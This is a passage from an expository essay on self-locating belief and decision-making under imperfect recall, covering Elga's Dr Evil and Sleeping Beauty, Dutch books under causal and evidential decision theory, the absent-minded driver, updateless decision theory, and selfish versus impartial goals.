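Amir and colleagues then trained teams of agents to move to goals, and compared teams where each agent had its own network with teams that shared one. When the reward favoured specialising, separate networks did better at first, but the advantage disappeared once agents with the shared network could sense one another. An agent that sees a teammate closer to the left-hand goal can head for the right-hand one, so it doesn't need an identifier to work out which part of the task is its own.

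## Deciding when several positions look the same from inside

The two machines at the gate could work out their best shared rule without asking how likely each was to be A, but other decisions seem to depend on that kind of probability. In a case the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2004, Dr Evil is about to destroy the earth from an impregnable base on the moon when he gets a message from the Philosophy Defence Force, whom he knows to be truthful. The message says they have made an exact duplicate of him and put it in a replica of his base, where it is now reading the same message. They will treat the duplicate well if it surrenders and torture it if it doesn't.

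Dr Evil had taken for granted that he was Dr Evil, but his duplicate does too, with the same apparent memories and the same view of the control panel. Elga argues that each of them should have a credence of 1/2 that he is the duplicate. If Dr Evil is sufficiently afraid of torture, he should therefore surrender, even though the defence force can't reach him.

### The case for equal credence

Elga's general principle is that an agent should give equal credence to two positions if they belong to the same possible world and the agent couldn't tell them apart from inside. The principle applies only within a single world, so it doesn't make a world with a thousand duplicates of Dr Evil more likely than a world with one.

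He supports it with a story about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, experimenters toss a coin that has a 1/10 chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. Al and the duplicate then wake in states that neither can tell apart. Let a be the credence that each should have in being Al.

1. The coin has nothing to do with who is who, so each should give credence a/10 to "heads, and I am Al" and 9(1 − a)/10 to "tails, and I am the duplicate".
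2. Now change the story so that only one of them wakes up: Al if the coin lands heads, the duplicate if it lands tails. According to Elga, whoever wakes up should still have credence 1/10 in heads, because he has no evidence about the toss.
3. This person knows that one of the two combinations in the first step is true. Someone in the original story who learned the same thing should end up with the same credence, so a/10 divided by the sum of a/10 and 9(1 − a)/10 must equal 1/10.
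4. The only solution is a = 1/2.

The second step is open to doubt. Suppose someone thinks that anyone in Al's situation should be 90% sure of being Al. He will then treat being awake as evidence that Al is the one who woke, and his credence in heads will rise to 1/2. Elga has to say that this is a mistake, but a person who rejects equal credence has no independent reason to agree. Brian Weatherson also objected that having no evidence either way may justify having no precise credence, rather than a credence of exactly one half.

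*Against Self-Location* objects that Dr Evil's credence has nothing to measure. When the professor who dozed off in his office wondered what time it was, other people could also wonder when he had woken, and facts about how long people sleep were relevant to the answer. The paper calls Dr Evil's uncertainty pure because nobody else can wonder whether Dr Evil is Dr Evil, and no physical process put a person in one of the two bases instead of the other.

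A small change can turn pure uncertainty into the professor's kind. Suppose experimenters make two copies of a woman and tell both that they will dye the left copy's hair blue and the right copy's hair green. Until a copy learns her position or sees her hair, her uncertainty is pure. But if one of the dyes also makes the eyes sting, and neither copy knows which, an outsider can ask whether the copy with sore eyes has blue hair, which is an ordinary question about the world.

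The distinction seems sound, but the paper makes a much stronger claim, that reason permits any consistent credences in pure cases. A defender of Elga can reply that equal credence is a response to having the same evidence for both positions and doesn't require an underlying physical process. If Dr Evil may be 99% sure that he is the original, his duplicate may be too, and this policy makes one member of every such pair almost certain of something false.

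Nick Bostrom gives a similar argument about prisoners in cells, 90% of which are blue on the outside, where no prisoner can see the outside of their own cell. If they all bet on blue, 90% of them win. *Against Self-Location* holds that such an argument assumes the goal of having as many prisoners as possible win, and that the 90% credence in blue merely encodes that goal. Cases with explicit payoffs make it easier to judge whether a credence can be separated from what the agent cares about.

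### Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, an agent is uncertain about both the world and her own position in it. On Sunday, experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

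Elga argued in 2000 that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 when she wakes. She could be in any of three positions: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. The last two belong to the same world and look the same from inside, so she should give them equal credence. Suppose she then learns that it is Monday. The experimenters wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could wait until that night to toss it, and she should surely have credence 1/2 in heads when a fair coin is still to be tossed. The first two positions are therefore also equally likely. All three get 1/3, and only one of them follows heads. People who accept this answer, known as thirders, also point out that if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of all wakings would follow heads.

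David Lewis replied in 2001 that the answer is 1/2. Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, when she already knew that she would wake up and be unable to tell what day it was. She has now woken up and can't tell what day it is, so she has learned nothing that bears on the coin. Halfers can accept that a third of all wakings follow heads. But the coin lands heads in half of all experiments, and they see no reason to count wakings instead of experiments.

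Lewis's answer has an awkward consequence. If Beauty gives 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two tails wakings, and then learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads should rise to (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. She would then be 2/3 confident that a fair coin will land heads, even if no one has tossed it yet. "Double halfers" avoid this by keeping her credence in heads at 1/2 even after she learns the day, but they have to give up ordinary conditioning for this kind of information. *Against Self-Location* favours double halving. It holds that reason may fix Beauty's credences in the two worlds, but not how she divides her credence in tails between Monday and Tuesday.

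### A coupon at every waking

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a coupon that pays 1 if the coin landed tails and nothing if heads. What is the most she should pay for it?

Whether Beauty should buy a coupon depends on her decision theory as well as her credence. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent weighs what an act would bring about, while under *evidential decision theory*, she weighs what she should expect given that she does it. Buying a coupon on Monday doesn't cause Beauty to buy another on Tuesday, since she will have forgotten the first one. But she will be in the same state of mind on both days, so if she buys now, she should expect to buy at any other waking too.

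Let h be Beauty's credence in heads and x the price of the coupon. If she follows causal decision theory, she counts only the coupon in front of her. It is worth 1 − h to her, so she buys when x is at most 1 − h.

If she follows evidential theory, she expects to buy two coupons if the coin landed tails and one if it landed heads. She buys when

2(1 − h)(1 − x) − hx ≥ 0,

which means that x is at most 2(1 − h) / (2 − h). The highest prices are therefore:

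| | Credence 1/3 in heads | Credence 1/2 in heads |
|---|---|---|
| Causal theory | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Evidential theory | 4/5 | 2/3 |

Beauty can also decide which plan she would like to follow on Sunday, when thirders and halfers agree that her credence in heads is 1/2. A plan to buy at every waking loses x if the coin lands heads and gains 2(1 − x) if it lands tails, an average of 1 − 3x/2, so it is worth following up to a price of 2/3. Only two of the four combinations match this plan: causal theory with credence 1/3 and evidential theory with credence 1/2.

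An evidential thirder pays too much. At a price of 3/4 she buys at every waking, so she loses 3/4 on heads and gains 1/2 on tails, an average loss of 1/8. A bookmaker can make the loss certain by also offering her a fair bet on Sunday, in which she wins 5/8 on heads and loses 5/8 on tails. She then loses 1/8 however the coin lands. This is a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that is sure to lose overall.

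A causal halfer values the coupon too low. She won't pay more than 0.5 for it, and if she issues coupons herself, she will sell them for 0.6. She then makes 0.6 on heads and loses 0.8 on tails. If she also takes a fair Sunday bet that pays her 0.7 on tails and costs her 0.7 on heads, she loses 0.1 either way.

R. A. Briggs set out this pattern in 2010: thirders can avoid a sure loss by following causal theory, and halfers by following evidential theory. Game theorists had already found half of it. Three years before Elga's paper on Beauty, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, described an agent who acts once or twice, depending on chance, and can't tell these occasions apart. If he thinks like a halfer, he will accept a bet that gains $1.10 if he acts once and loses $1 each time if he acts twice. He then loses 45 cents on average,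 because he takes the losing bet twice. Piccione and Rubinstein took this as a problem for the halfer's credences, but it arises only if the agent treats each bet separately. An evidential halfer would expect to lose $2 if he acts twice, and so would refuse the bet.

Vincent Conitzer argued in 2015 that evidential decision theory still doesn't protect halfers. In his variant of the problem, evidential agents accept a Dutch book whatever their credence. Some of Beauty's wakings in this variant look different to her but are mirror images of each other, and his argument requires that her choice at one is evidence of her choice at the other. An evidential halfer can escape by denying this, but the denial would be odd because she relies on the same kind of evidence when two wakings look identical.

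Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes how betting might help determine what Beauty should believe. One can turn the problem into a decision, see what each candidate credence leads her to do, and judge whether that was reasonable. This settles little in the coupon case, because a Beauty who pays up to 2/3 may be a causal thirder or an evidential halfer, and nothing she does with the coupon will reveal which.

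### The absent-minded driver

Unlike in Sleeping Beauty, the agent's choices in Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example affect how many times he has to decide. A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home on the motorway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and passing both means spending the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and at the second he won't remember whether he has already passed the first.

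Without randomness he can't get home, since a plan to exit would make him turn off at the first exit. His best plan is to continue, which gets him 1. But when he reaches an exit, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, and that exiting is therefore worth 2 on average. So he wants to change his plan, although he has learned nothing he didn't expect. If he now concludes that he would have turned off at the first exit as well, he must be at the first exit, and should continue.

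Randomness helps him but doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose he continues with probability p at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. On every trip he comes to the first exit, and on two thirds of trips he comes to the second. Counting as a thirder would, his credence that this is the first exit is 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. He then reconsiders p for the rest of the journey. If this is the first exit, a new value of p is worth 4p − 3p², and if it is the second, p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. Weighting these by 3/5 and 2/5 gives

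8/5 + (6/5)p − (9/5)p².

The best value is now p = 1/3, which appears to be worth 9/5, while keeping to 2/3 appears to be worth only 8/5. But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at both exits would average 1, less than the 4/3 he would average by keeping to 2/3. He could have predicted in the bar that reconsidering would make things worse.

The calculation treats the two exits differently. It keeps his credence at 3/5, which assumes that he used the old plan at the first exit, but it also assumes that his new choice will apply at the second. If he updated his credence each time he changed p, and kept adjusting both, he would settle on p = 4/9. The average payoff of that plan is about 1.19, which is still below 4/3.

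Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that there is any paradox. They argue that the driver at an exit controls only what he does there, and should take his behaviour at the other exit as given, whether past or future. Since he will reason the same way at both exits, they ask which value of p he would have no reason to depart from at either.

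Take p = 2/3 and credence 3/5 again. If he exits, he gets 0 at the first exit and 4 at the second:

(3/5)(0) + (2/5)(4) = 8/5.

If he continues at the first exit, he will exit at the second with probability 1/3 and continue with probability 2/3, which is worth (1/3)(4) + (2/3)(1) = 2. If he continues at the second, he gets 1:

(3/5)(2) + (2/5)(1) = 8/5.

He has no reason to prefer either act, so he can follow the plan. This is true only when p is 2/3. If he intended to continue more often than that, exiting would look better when he reached an exit, and if he intended to continue less often, continuing would look better.

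The driver expects 4/3 in the bar but 8/5 at an exit, even though he has received no good news about this trip. The 4/3 is an average over trips, while the 8/5 is an average over visits to exits. The average over visits is higher because it counts trips that reach both exits twice, but counts trips that end badly at the first exit only once.

This solution explains why he need not abandon his plan, but it gives him no reason to randomise at 2/3 once he is on the road, since exiting for certain looks just as good to him. Piccione and Rubinstein call this way of reasoning the "modified multiself" approach because it treats the driver at each exit as a separate self. They prove that it never gives an agent reason to abandon a best plan, but they don't regard it as the only reasonable view. A driver might instead think that he will repeat his current decision if he comes to another exit.

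A driver who follows evidential theory does think this, and applies it to the past as well. If he also reasons like a double halfer, he has learned nothing about how the trip will end, because he was certain to reach an exit. He therefore maximises 4p − 3p² on the road, just as he did in the bar. The other two combinations go wrong in opposite directions:

| Credences and decision theory | Probability of continuing | Average payoff |
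|---|---|---|
| Thirder, causal | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Halfer, causal | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Thirder, evidential | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Halfer, evidential | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The causal halfer assigns a trip the same total credence whether it includes one exit or two. Under the best plan, his credence that he is at the first exit is therefore 2/3. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so he wants to continue more often than he planned.

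### When acting from inside agrees with the best plan

The same two combinations succeed with the driver and with the coupon, and this isn't a coincidence. In game theory, an agent has *imperfect recall* if it forgets something it once knew or did. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) generalise the two ways of forming credences in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. In *generalised thirding*, the credence in a position is the expected number of visits to it, divided by the expected number of visits to all positions that look the same. In *generalised double halving*, the agent assigns credences to complete histories and counts each history once, however many of these positions it contains.

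A plan is an equilibrium for one of the combinations if an agent who follows it never finds a reason to depart. Tewolde and colleagues show that every best plan is an equilibrium for evidential theory with double halving, and that every equilibrium for that combination is also an equilibrium for causal theory with thirding. Their work builds on a 2022 working paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer.

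The link with causal theory comes from calculus. For the driver, the value of continuing minus the value of exiting, at a single exit, is

(4 − 6p) / (1 + p).

The numerator is the slope of 4p − 3p², the rate at which the plan's value rises as p increases. The denominator is the expected number of exits he reaches. In general, the gain a causal thirder expects from changing one act is the slope of the plan's value divided by the expected number of visits. No small change improves a best plan, so she has no reason to change anything when she is following one. The theorem about interchangeable team-mates uses the same link between a small change by all the players together and a change by one player.

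But a bad plan can also be an equilibrium. *Imperfect-Recall Games* has a longer version of the drive with three exits. Only the third leads home, which is worth 6, and everything else is worth 0. Suppose the driver always exits. He knows he is at the first exit, and continuing once would only take him to the second, where he would turn off. According to causal theory he has no reason to change, though he gets nothing. Continuing with probability 2/3 would get him 6 × (2/3)² × (1/3) = 8/9 on average. An evidential driver sees this because he expects any change in his rule to apply at all three exits.

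Evidential theory doesn't help when the choices look different. In another example from *Imperfect-Recall Games*, an agent in effect plays Hi-Lo with herself. She chooses twice, and by the second time she has forgotten her first choice but knows that she is making her second. Like two separate players, she can end up in an equilibrium where she chooses Low both times and gets 1 instead of 2. Replacing the 2 with a million wouldn't remove this equilibrium, so the loss can be arbitrarily large.

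An agent who starts out with the best plan can therefore carry it out using either of the two good combinations, but an agent who has to work out what to do partway through may get stuck with a much worse plan.

### Predictors and simulations

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* whether this result extends to agents whose choices someone else predicts. In *Newcomb's problem*, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Evidential theory recommends taking only the opaque box. Causal theory usually recommends taking both, because the agent can no longer affect what is in the opaque box.

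But the predictor may have made its prediction by simulating the agent, and the simulated agent can't tell that it is a simulation. If the agent has credence 1/2 that it is the simulation, causal theory recommends taking one box. In the simulation this choice causes the predictor to put in the million, and outside it costs only $1,000, so it is better by $499,500 on average. (This assumes that the simulated agent cares about money that its original will receive.)

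A less reliable predictor makes Newcomb's problem resemble Sleeping Beauty. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the box according to the simulated choice, and on heads it fills the box at random. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails. A halfer's credence that she is in the simulation is 1/4, and a thirder's is 1/3. Both take one box if the prize is a million dollars, but they can disagree when it is smaller. Planning to take one box raises the chance of getting a prize G by 1/2 and costs $1,000, so it is worthwhile when G is above $2,000. A causal thirder has the same threshold, because she takes one box when G/3 exceeds two thirds of $1,000. A causal halfer requires G/4 to exceed three quarters of $1,000, so she departs from the best plan and takes both boxes when G is between $2,000 and $3,000.

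Cooper and colleagues want a similar treatment for cases in which no one runs a simulation and one agent's behaviour merely resembles another's. Dorothea faces a prisoner's dilemma with her twin, Theodora, who chooses twice and forgets her first choice in between. Suppose that if Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability

1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea can imagine that Theodora makes each choice by running three simulations of Dorothea, then taking the majority's action with probability 5/6 and the other action with probability 1/6. This gives the same formula. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so as a thirder she has credence 1/7 that she is the real one. Causal theory with these credences is compatible with the best plan.

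Cooper and colleagues extend the method to any smooth dependence of one agent's behaviour on another's. If a tiny change in an agent's probabilities can make another agent's behaviour jump, then in some cases no reasonable self-locating credences will always make causal theory agree with the best plan. It is also questionable whether Dorothea should believe she might be a simulation when she has no evidence that anyone is running one. Her credence of 1/7 seems to be chosen to get the right answer. Anyone who already suspects that such credences only encode goals will take this as confirmation.

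### How hard the best plan is to find

An agent that remembers everything can find its best plan efficiently, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With imperfect recall, finding the best plan is *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient method for it would also yield efficient methods for a large family of problems for which none are known.

Tewolde and colleagues show this with a logic puzzle. Suppose you have a long list of conditions such as "P is true, or Q is false, or R is true", and want to know whether you can make all of them hold at once. Turn the list into a game as follows:

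1. Chance picks one condition from the list without telling the agent which.
2. The agent has to call each of the condition's three letters true or false, one after another. Each time it knows which letter it is deciding on, but not what came before.
3. It gets 1 if its answers make the condition hold and 0 if they don't.

The agent has to treat P the same way wherever it comes up, so it has a plan worth exactly 1 only if some assignment satisfies the whole list. Finding the best plan is therefore at least as hard as solving the puzzle. Unlike the driver, the agent in this game always remembers whether it has already faced the same choice. It forgets only what it was asked and what it answered.

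A plan that a causal thirder has no reason to change, called a causal equilibrium, is easier to find. Tewolde and colleagues show that a computer can look for one by starting with any plan and repeatedly adjusting it in the direction that improves it fastest. Finding an exact answer may still take very long, but *Imperfect-Recall Games* reports that a moderately precise one can always be found in reasonable time. The same is true for evidential theory with double halving if the number of options at each choice has a fixed limit. Without that limit, there is probably no efficient method. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether the fact that causal equilibria are easier to find is a reason to prefer them. It may be for a machine with little time, but a causal equilibrium can be a bad plan, such as the driver's plan of always turning off at the first exit.

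When several forgetful players compete, the game may have no stable solution. Suppose a goalkeeper faces the footballer who has to choose the same side twice without remembering her first choice. If she favours one side, he will dive that way. If she tosses a coin each time, half of her attempts fail because the choices don't match, so she would do better to pick one side and stick to it. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes her forgetfulness about what she chose from the driver's absent-mindedness about whether he has chosen at all, and shows that either can leave a game without a Nash equilibrium when players randomise separately at each choice. Tossing one coin beforehand and following it both times would restore an equilibrium, but she would have to carry the result with her, which is a kind of memory. *On Equilibria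 in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) shows that every finite game has an equilibrium if the only requirement is that no separate self has a reason to change its act.

### Choosing a policy from outside

In both the coupon example and the driver's, the plan made in advance served as the standard for judging everything else. It required no credence about which waking or which exit was the present one. Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory*, which he proposed in 2009, makes this the whole method. The agent doesn't ask what to do given where it probably is. It compares whole policies and picks the policy π with the highest value of

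Σ P(w) U(w, π),

where the sum is over possible worlds w, P(w) is the credence in w before any observations, and U(w, π) is how well things go in w if the agent follows π wherever it finds itself. The agent then does whatever the policy prescribes for what it sees. The sum contains worlds but no positions within them, so thirders and halfers will calculate the same result.

Beauty's policy is to pay up to 2/3, and the driver's is to continue with probability 2/3. Arbital's *absentminded driver* contrasts the few lines of algebra this takes with the trouble the problem has given causal decision theory. A journal devoted an entire volume to the problem. The best rule for the two machines at the gate was also a policy. If they had reasoned from inside instead, each would have been willing to toss a fair coin only if its credence in being A was 1/2. With any other credence, it would have preferred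 to go up for certain or down for certain, although the best shared rule had not changed.

An agent that chooses in this way must sometimes do what it knows will leave it worse off. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, he asks you for $100, and if it lands heads, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on tails. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. But suppose you first hear of the arrangement when he tells you that the coin has landed tails. Paying will cost you $100 and bring you nothing in the actual world. Under updateless decision theory, you should still pay. Defenders accept the loss because an agent with this policy does well on average, while critics see no reason to pay for the sake of a world that you know is not actual.

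The agent also has to decide how far to step back from its current situation when choosing a policy. Cooper and colleagues point out that if a predictor in Newcomb's problem relied on the agent's DNA at birth, a causal theorist planning at any time after birth would still want to take both boxes. Only a plan made before birth could influence the prediction, and nobody makes such plans. A supporter of the policy approach can imagine an earlier standpoint or choose the policy on evidential grounds, but either choice needs its own defence.

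Positions the agent is unlikely to reach also have little effect on a policy's value. If the agent faces a choice with small probability ε, a mistake there that reduces its payoff by 1 lowers the policy's value by only ε. *Imperfect-Recall Games* argues that this is the right way to measure mistakes for AI agents and teams, though someone who has just reached that position may well disagree. If the probability is zero, the policy's value doesn't depend on the choice. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass deal with this by having players commit to a strategy before the game starts, but requiring that it remain optimal even at points the players don't expect to reach.

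Beauty may also want to know how likely the coin is to have landed heads. A policy specifies what she should pay for a coupon and what she should say if someone rewards her for accurate answers, and the best answer depends on whether the reward comes once per waking or once per experiment. Some people take this to mean that there is nothing further to know. Others think a question as clear as "Is it Tuesday?" should have a reasonable answer even when no reward is attached.

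Dr Evil's problem is harder for the policy approach than Beauty's, because U has to measure how well things go in a whole world, and Dr Evil and his duplicate want different things. If Dr Evil had cared only about himself and chosen a policy the day before, he would have chosen never to surrender, since the torture would happen to someone else. The duplicate remembers making that choice, but if he keeps to it, the defence force will torture him, although the policy serves only Dr Evil.

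## How selfish and altruistic goals change the need to know which agent one is

Dr Evil and his duplicate know the same things but want different outcomes, because each wants to escape torture himself. The two machines at the gate want the same outcome, but each still has to find out whether it is A or B. So an agent may need to know who it is to tell which outcome serves its own goals, or to tell what its act will do.

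*Selfless Desires* (Nolan 2005) describes an imaginary case in which two amnesiacs, D and E, wake in identical wards. They learn that E will recover smoothly and that D has hours of painful surgery ahead. Each hopes that he is not D. Neither has anything to decide, so learning which patient he is would only tell him whether the news is good or bad for him.

In the notation of centred worlds, a goal that doesn't refer to its holder gives each world a value U(w). A self-regarding goal needs U(w, t, i), because the same world can be good for one individual and bad for another. Let C(w, t, i) be the agent's credence that it is individual i at time t in world w, and let r(a, w, t, i) be the world that results if that individual then does a. For an agent with a self-regarding goal, act a is worth

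Σ C(w, t, i) U(r(a, w, t, i), t, i).

The agent's position affects both the result r and the value of that result. If the goal is impartial, the value depends only on the world:

Σ C(w, t, i) U(r(a, w, t, i)).

The agent's position is still inside r, because what an act does can depend on who does it.

### Ten for one or four for each

Suppose one of two agents, A and B, has to press one of two buttons. Whoever presses it, the left button gives 10 to A and nothing to B, and the right button gives 4 to each. The agent at the buttons has credence 1/2 that it is A.

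An egoist, which cares only about its own payoff, compares 5 with 4 and presses left. If it learns that it is B, it compares 0 with 4 and switches to right. An agent that maximises the sum of the payoffs compares 10 with 8, presses left, and has no reason to switch whichever agent it turns out to be.

If the egoist knows which agent it is, it gets 10 as A and 4 as B, an average of 7. Without this information, it averages 5, so the information is worth 2 to it. The information is worth nothing to the agent that maximises the sum.

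The uncertain egoist ranks the buttons by the average payoff to A and B, although it cares about only one of them. The economist John Harsanyi described moral judgement in a similar way in the 1950s. His impartial observer judges a society as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. If the number of people is fixed, ranking by the average gives the same order as ranking by the sum, so the uncertain egoist and the impartial agent press the same button.

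The egoist agrees with the impartial agent here but is still not impartial, because it would press right if its credence in being A fell below 0.4, even though the two averages would still be 5 and 4. An impartial agent can know that it is B and still press left, so it doesn't have to be ignorant of who it is or pretend to be.

Egoists can also be worse off on average when the agent choosing a button knows who it is. Suppose a coin toss decides whether A or B chooses. If the chooser doesn't know who it is, it presses left, and the two agents average 5. If it does know, A presses left and B presses right, and the average over both agents and both results of the toss is (10 + 0 + 4 + 4)/4 = 4.5. An egoist that didn't yet know whether it would be A or B, or whether it would be the chooser, would therefore want the chooser to stay ignorant, but if it became the chooser, it would want to know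 who it was.

### When the buttons depend on who presses them

Now suppose B's buttons are swapped, while A's work as before. If B presses left, each agent gets 4, and if B presses right, A gets 10 and B gets nothing.

The agent that maximises the sum now needs to know which agent it is. If it doesn't know, either button gives a total of 9 on average, but if it knows, it can always get a total of 10. The egoist no longer needs to know, because pressing left is better for it whether it is A or B. As A it gets 10 instead of 4, and as B it gets 4 instead of nothing.

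| Gain from learning which agent one is | Egoist | Agent that maximises the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons work alike for A and B | 2 | 0 |
| B's buttons are swapped | 0 | 1 |

Altruists do not always have less need than egoists to know who they are. An agent with an impartial goal can tell which outcome is good without knowing who it is, but it may still need to know this to predict what its act will do. Sometimes only the impartial agent needs to know who it is. At a dinner, for example, every selfish guest can follow the rule "eat what is on the plate in front of you" without knowing who they are. A guest who wants the food to go to the hungriest person has to find out who is sitting where.

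A goal can also refer to its holder without being selfish. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives the example of two nationalists who believe in "my country right or wrong". They may be willing to die for their countries and be alike in every way they could describe without naming a country, but they want different outcomes if they live in different countries. A parent who wants her own child to be safe has the same kind of goal. Conversely, François might want François to be safe without thinking of François as himself. That goal ranks worlds without reference to his position in them, though it is far from impartial.

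### Helping Nora

In an example from Cappelen and Dever, Herman closes a door to keep Nora safe. He seems to act without using his own position, since none of the beliefs and desires that explain his act is about him. According to *Thinking Selflessly* (Lima, 2017), Cappelen and Dever generalise from this case to Perry's and conclude that if Herman can act without a self-locating belief, Perry could have stopped in the supermarket without believing that he was Perry.

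Lima changes the example by putting a second woman, Nira, in the room and making a hug the thing that will keep Nora safe. Herman has the same beliefs and desire about Nora in three versions of the story:

1. He sees Nora, thinks "she is Nora", and hugs her.
2. He sees Nora and thinks that she is someone else, but someone who is also in danger and whom a hug would also help. He wants this woman to be safe too, so he hugs her.
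3. He sees Nira, thinks "she is Nora", and hugs Nira.

In the second version, Herman's hug satisfies his desire that Nora be safe, but only by luck. In the third, he hugs the wrong woman. Lima concludes that the beliefs and desire about Nora don't explain the first hug by themselves. Herman also needs a belief that identifies the woman in front of him. Lima calls an indexical belief "selfish" if it identifies the agent and "selfless" if it identifies something else. Herman needs only a selfless belief, but Perry needs a selfish one because he has to straighten his own sack.

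Part of this argument depends on the principle that beliefs and desires that explain one act can't also explain a different one, which seems too strong. If someone is thirsty and believes that both glasses on the table contain water, her thirst and belief can explain her picking up either. But the third version of Herman's story is different, since hugging Nira does nothing for Nora and makes sense only because Herman has mistaken one woman for the other.

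Cappelen and Dever could rightly reply that confusing Nira with Nora is an ordinary mistake about identity, like failing to realise that Hesperus is Phosphorus. But Herman picks out the woman he means by her position relative to him. "The woman in front of me is Nora" is true at Herman's position and false at that of someone facing Nira. A belief can therefore be selfless in Lima's sense and still be self-locating.

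Herman doesn't need to know that he is Herman. He could have rescued Nora even if he had forgotten his name and his whole past, because his goal already determines which outcome is good. But he does need to know where she is relative to him, so that he puts his arms around the right person. *De Se Attitudes and Action* (Ninan 2019) gives an example with the same division between goal and belief. Mary flaps her arms because she wants Sam to laugh. Her desire is about Sam, but she would naturally express the belief that guides her as "Sam will laugh if I flap my arms like this".

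*Group Action and Indexical Beliefs* (Lima 2020) gives two further cases. In the first, Andrew is sitting opposite Juliana in a cafeteria when a friend phones to say that the Brazilian professor is in danger and that he must push her to the floor. He knows that the woman opposite is Juliana but not that she is the professor, so he does nothing until he realises that *she* is in danger. In the second, Andrew is a forest ranger who sees Juliana on a security camera, running from a bear. He phones Jasmin, who is driving a patrol car nearby, and directs her to the spot. Andrew doesn't need to know where he is in relation to Juliana, who may be miles away. But Jasmin has to steer, and she can't follow his directions without knowing where she is and which way she is facing.

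### Wanting a world without oneself

Lewis held that all desires are self-locating, and that to want peace is to want to be someone who lives in a peaceful world. Nolan argues that this account misdescribes many ordinary desires, because people have preferences between worlds in which they never exist.

The clearest example is a wish never to have been born. On Lewis's account, this would have to be a wish for the property of not existing, which nothing in any world has. The wish would then be impossible to satisfy, yet there are many possible worlds in which the wisher was never born. Lewis might doubt that anybody has such a desire, since no one can act to fulfil it. Nolan replies that such a desire could explain resentment towards one's parents, or a willingness to pay a charlatan who claims to have a time machine.

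Selfless preferences are more common and make a stronger case. Nolan compares two worlds in which he never exists. In one, kidnappers torture his parents to death six months before he would have been conceived. In the other, his parents live happily together after finding that they can't have children. He much prefers the second. Many people also prefer that the Axis lose the Second World War, even if they themselves would then never have been born.

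A value U(w, t, i) is undefined for worlds where i doesn't exist. Giving all those worlds the value 0 would make Nolan indifferent to what happened to his parents there. Using the positions of people who live in those worlds doesn't help either, because on Lewis's account a desire for one of those positions is a desire to be one of those people.

Turner defends Lewis by changing the test for whether a world satisfies a person's desire. Turner asks whether she has the desired property *at* that world, as judged from outside it, whereas the natural test is whether she has it *in* that world, which requires her to exist there. A person has a property at a world if the proposition formed by combining the person with the property is true of that world. For example, if a man called Sadsack wants not to exist, any world without him satisfies his desire, because "Sadsack does not exist" is true of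 it. Similarly, combining Turner with the property of living in a peaceful world gives "there is world peace", which can be true of a world that doesn't contain him.

An objector may say that this combination really gives "Turner is such that there is world peace", which is about Turner and so can't be true where Turner doesn't exist. In response, Turner is willing to replace properties with functions, so that the object of a desire takes a person and returns a proposition. For the desire for peace, the function returns "there is world peace" whoever the person is. He admits that this may be a concession, but thinks it makes the theory easier to defend.

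This seems to solve Nolan's problem, and Neil Feit has also defended the property theory against it. But Turner's function is much like Perry's belief states, which also take a person and return a proposition. It also makes the theory look less like one on which everything a person wants is about herself. When the function returns the same proposition for everyone, it makes no difference which person it takes, and one might as well give the desire a value U(w) that depends only on the world.

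The dispute can affect choice when someone evaluates a rule from a standpoint at which it isn't settled who will exist, even though anyone who is choosing already exists. From that standpoint, the price an altruist should pay for a coupon can depend on whether she cares about worlds in which she doesn't exist.

### When everyone succeeds and everyone does worse

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls a moral theory agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aims, and agent-relative if it gives different people different aims. He shows that when people with agent-relative aims each do what is best by their own aims, the outcome can be worse by all of those aims.

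One of his cases concerns two parents who can't communicate. Each can either help her own child or give the other parent's child a somewhat greater benefit. Suppose a parent can spare her own child 4 hours of pain or the other child 6. Whatever the other parent does, each parent spares her own child 4 more hours by helping it. If both do so, each child is spared 4 hours, but each would have been spared 6 if both parents had helped the other's child.

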